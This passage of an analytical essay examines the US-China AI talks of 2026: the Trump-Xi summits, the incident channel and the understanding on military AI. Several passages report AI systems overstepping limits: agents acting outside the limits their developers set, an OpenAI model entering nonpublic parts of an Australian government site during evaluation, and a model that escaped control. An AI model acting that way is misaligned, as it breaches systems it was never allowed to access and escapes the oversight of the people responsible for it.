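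Personal diplomacy mattered less than the leaders' own accounts suggest. The calls of March 2020 and July 2022 did not prevent the trouble that followed, and the meetings in Woodside and South Korea succeeded after officials had done most of the work. The characters of Trump and Xi cannot explain why the pandemic ended in recriminations and the trade war in a truce, because the same two men were in charge both times. The more obvious difference is that in 2025 each leader could lift the measures hurting the other side, whereas neither could stop the virus.

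This record counts against the strongest form of the structural claim, because two rivals with no authority above them stepped back several times, under both Biden and Trump. But these were particular confrontations, and the competition in AI continued, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after 1962. A defender of the structural claim could fairly reply that neither the tariff disputes nor the balloon incident offered either side a decisive strategic advantage.

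### What these episodes cannot show

Nobody outside Xi's circle knows how frightened he was in any of these episodes. There are no recordings like those from Kennedy's White House, and Scobell and colleagues interviewed policymakers and analysts, not the two presidents. The "pressure" in the table is therefore inferred from events at the time, a weakness shared by Holsti's study of 1914.

The nine episodes are not independent either. The chip controls helped spoil the Geneva talks, and China's use of rare earths in 2025 was partly a delayed response to those controls. Xi led China throughout, so the period does not show how another Chinese leader would have behaved. And because none of the confrontations led to war, they cannot show what distinguishes crises that do.

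No episode involved a danger from AI that both leaders felt at once, and this is the most important gap. COVID-19 was urgent and threatened both countries, but it was not a technology that either wanted to own. The Geneva talks concerned dangerous AI, but only the Americans seemed alarmed. In Lima both leaders acknowledged a danger from AI that neither expected to face soon. The closest case came in spring 2026, when a new American model, Anthropic's Mythos, alarmed officials in both capitals.

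## The 2026 talks on AI as a test

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. These meetings are the best test so far of whether a common fear of AI can bring the two rivals together, because Mythos had alarmed officials in both capitals and their governments then started to talk. But the presidents were also trying to settle a trade war, and Trump faced congressional elections, so the talks alone do not show that fear was the cause.

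### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. His remarks, reported by China's state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), were about promoting AI as well as governing it, and he named no particular danger. AI was a small part of the summit, where the leaders mainly advertised a new relationship of "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity", since Washington got deals and Beijing got a doctrine.

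The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that by 21 July officials were planning to hold the AI talks in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Over the summer, several AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, and OpenAI slowed its training. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over what he considered reckless risks. Another safety researcher at the company said publicly that there was a 10 per cent chance AI would kill everyone within a decade. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that public concern was growing even before the presidents met.

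On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They mostly discussed trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI a single sentence at the end. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), Bessent said the next day that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. He also said the two sides had agreed on a formal channel with an emergency hotline, and wanted a common view of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control.

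Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026) reports that on the day of their main meeting, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The military work may prove just as useful, because General Milley needed eight days to reach his Chinese counterpart in 2020.

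### The American and Chinese texts

Each government published its own account of the September agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table compares the two accounts, as well as what officials on each side said about wider rules and the November meeting.

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
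| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Wider rules | No move towards global governance | The United Nations as the main channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If Xi did agree, his government has still not adopted the term. Its September text uses "AI" throughout, and in Xinhua's account of the November meeting, Xi speaks of AI and only Trump speaks of super intelligence.

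The American name also suggests more than the talks guarantee. They cover AI in general, so neither government has committed to discussing AI that far exceeds human ability. Delegates could spend a whole session on chatbot fraud and still satisfy both texts.

The governments disagree more seriously about who should make rules. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, on the day Stan's article appeared, Guo called the talks an important part of relations between the two countries but said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. A private line between the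 two governments is compatible with both positions, which may be why they could agree to have one.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the exchanges to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

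Relations were less friendly in the days before the meeting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether a US pact with nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI but said the two sides were still in touch about the meeting, as Zeng (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

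The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, and later said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

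Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, in a television interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

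These are different promises. A drone that chose its own target would break the first, but it might be consistent with the last if a general had approved the operation. Without an agreed text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which promise the presidents made. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, although Xi's call for human control could cover them.

Also on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to a declaration with Vladimir Putin. In the full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and do not mention AI. Trump and Xi could have used the declaration to record a promise about military AI. Russia may have been the obstacle, since it had opposed similar wording on nuclear weapons before.

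### Whether the November dialogue took place

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November happened. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting doesn't mention a session. Officials may have met without publicity, the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the dialogue, or they may have missed the November date. The only specific result either side has claimed from Shenzhen is the agreement Bessent described, which he credited to the presidents.

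Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend. The known agenda is economic. The presidents have to finish a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. They could also discuss AI, but a broad agreement at the summit would be surprising, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

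### What they did not agree

Neither government promised to slow AI development, and their texts set no limit on computing power or model capabilities. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He later said guardrails were good, which softens this, but the only concrete guardrail Bessent described concerned military decisions.

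They also published no threshold for using the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would count as serious enough and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without common criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

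An incident from June shows why the threshold matters. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been exposed. In New York, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, and this one probably would not have qualified. A rule requiring reports of any model that broke into a government's computers would have covered it.

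The Australian case also shows that companies may report accidents too late, which no threshold can fix. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that Australia's government did not hear about the breach until September. If a company can take three months to tell an ally that its model entered the ally's system, Washington may not know about an accident in time to warn Beijing. Another OpenAI model escaped on 20 September, the day Bessent and He were discussing AI in New York. It is unclear whether either man knew about it.

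### Whether the summer's accidents caused the talks

The summer's accidents cannot have caused the decision to hold the talks. Trump and Xi had agreed to them in May, and by 21 July, before OpenAI's first pause in August, officials were planning them for September.

The accidents may have changed what the talks were about. In July the talks were expected to cover the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property, according to Asia Times (2026). By late September the main result was a way to report incidents, and Bessent was talking about agents that escape control. This shift would make sense if the accidents had worried people. But the idea of an emergency channel was older, since Xi had seemed interested in one when he met Biden in 2023.

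Mythos is a more plausible cause, since the alarm about it came early enough to influence the May agreement. But Mythos was an American model, so a Chinese official could have feared it either because AI was becoming dangerous to everyone or because the United States had it and China did not. Only the first fear would make Washington a natural partner.

### Trade bargaining

Trade officials ran the talks, whereas a diplomat had led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024. Global Times reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism.

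The timing also fits a trade explanation. The September summit that created the AI dialogue also extended the trade truce, and China promised to buy American coal. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi's aim in May was to prolong the truce and gain time, and that Beijing hoped to head off new tariffs and export controls. A friendly conversation about the dangers of AI could have helped without requiring China to concede much.

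If AI were mainly a source of leverage, though, one side should have made a concession in return for it. The two countries seem to have made such a trade in 2025, over the H20 chip and rare-earth magnets, but no similar trade is visible in 2026. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still went ahead with the meeting. The presidents announced no new trade deal there, yet Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements.

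Trade officials may also have been in charge simply because their teams were on their eighth round of negotiations and knew each other, while other channels had repeatedly broken down. Trade explains who talked and when much better than it explains why they talked about AI, since two presidents who only wanted a pleasant atmosphere could have discussed only subjects like soybeans.

### Public alarm and the midterm elections

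A president responding to frightened voters would probably act after they became frightened and publicize what he had done. Trump agreed to the talks in May, well before the resignations and warnings of September. The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on a Friday night, a poor time to attract attention. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow development.

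Interest in AI persisted after the Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterm elections. Analysts told Reuters that Trump had gone to Shenzhen to improve his standing (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). But that benefit could have come from something other than AI. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) pointed to sales of farm products, which would help Trump in agricultural states.

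Public alarm may have worked indirectly, through AI companies. Shortly before the Washington summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing concerns about national security and new threats, and the heads of several AI companies attended the state dinner. But this would explain only the American side, because Xi does not face competitive elections and had been calling for AI to remain under human control without comparable pressure.

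### Friendship between Trump and Xi

The two presidents put on a show of friendship. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and they hugged at the foot of the aircraft stairs. Trump told Xi that as long as both of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Bessent spoke of their "great friendship" in his November speech, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能* (2026).

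An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief had argued in May that this relationship could produce an agreement on AI. It described Trump as a charismatic leader and Xi as a Machiavellian one, and suggested that their similar understanding of power would help them reach one. On this view, the presidents should be able to settle issues that their officials cannot, and their warmest meetings should achieve the most.

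The presidents' warm relations did not produce the incident channel. Bessent and He Lifeng worked on it the weekend before the Washington summit, so the presidents approved something their officials had prepared. The Shenzhen meeting was at least as warm but produced less in writing. Trump rated his meeting with Putin and Xi 12 out of 10, but their joint declaration did not mention the war in Ukraine.

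Friendship probably helped in a more modest way. Each presidential visit gave officials a deadline, and neither leader had to fear a public insult from the other. Their goodwill could fade quickly, as it did in the first months of the pandemic. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts doubt it will survive the new chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and the change in American politics.

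### Criminals and terrorists

The United States and China may have started to talk because both fear what other people could do with AI. Analysts told ABC News that terrorist attacks using AI could endanger both countries, and Friedman and Mundie thought this danger was the most likely to unite them. This shared fear would also explain why the governments wanted to cooperate without slowing down, since better models might help them catch criminals.

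But in that case the governments would probably have mentioned criminals, terrorists or stolen models in their agreement, and they wrote only of "risks" and "incidents". They do talk openly about crime elsewhere. In the same conversation in Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' cooperation against drugs and telephone and online fraud, and then turned to AI as a separate subject.

Bessent brought up misuse in his television interview. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This treats China's AI as the source of the problem, so it is an argument for competition. A shared fear of criminals may still have played a part in the private talks. The proposed alerts would presumably cover a major attack by hackers, and governments have good reason not to publish what they know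 about such threats.

### What the leaders said and what they felt

Xi and Trump both spoke about the dangers of AI. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump argued against global regulation but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

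None of this required them to give anything up. Xi had been saying similar things since at least 2025, and "human control" can mean control by the Communist Party as easily as safety from runaway AI. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan, so the two men cannot have spent long on AI.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of fear. A frightened president might restrain his own country's companies, admit an embarrassing accident to the rival, or at least make sure that somebody would answer the emergency line. Trump told the public he wanted to leave AI where it was. Some American companies paused, but by their own decision. In October, China proposed export controls on some AI technology, which could reflect concern about misuse or a wish to protect its own advances. The 1963 agreement on a hotline between the US and the Soviet Union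 specified the equipment and the route of the cable. Two months after Trump and Xi agreed on a hotline, neither government had said publicly who would run it.

The clearest fear on the American side is of China's AI, and that kind of fear encourages a race. Some Chinese commentators also see the talks this way. According to Asia Times, they believe Washington asked for the meeting because it was afraid of losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on China anyway. The new chip restrictions in November will not have changed their minds. These commentators do not speak for Xi, but their reaction shows how easily one country can interpret the other's worry about AI as worry about losing.

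The leaders may have been afraid even though they took no action that required a sacrifice. A president may hide his fear to avoid upsetting investors or weakening his position in negotiations, much as Kennedy hid his concession over the missiles in Turkey. Officials may also be more worried than their presidents. Bessent's plans for exchanging testing methods and reporting incidents suggest that he thinks American models could go wrong too.

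The evidence best fits a modest version of the shared-danger view. Some officials seem to regard AI accidents as a problem for both countries, and the presidents have let them work on it as long as the work does not slow AI development. The two governments have agreed to open a private line, which is the fourth of the five steps by which a leader might move from fear to cooperation. There is little sign that either president has taken the first three. The governments have not taken the fifth, because neither has offered a limit that the other could check.
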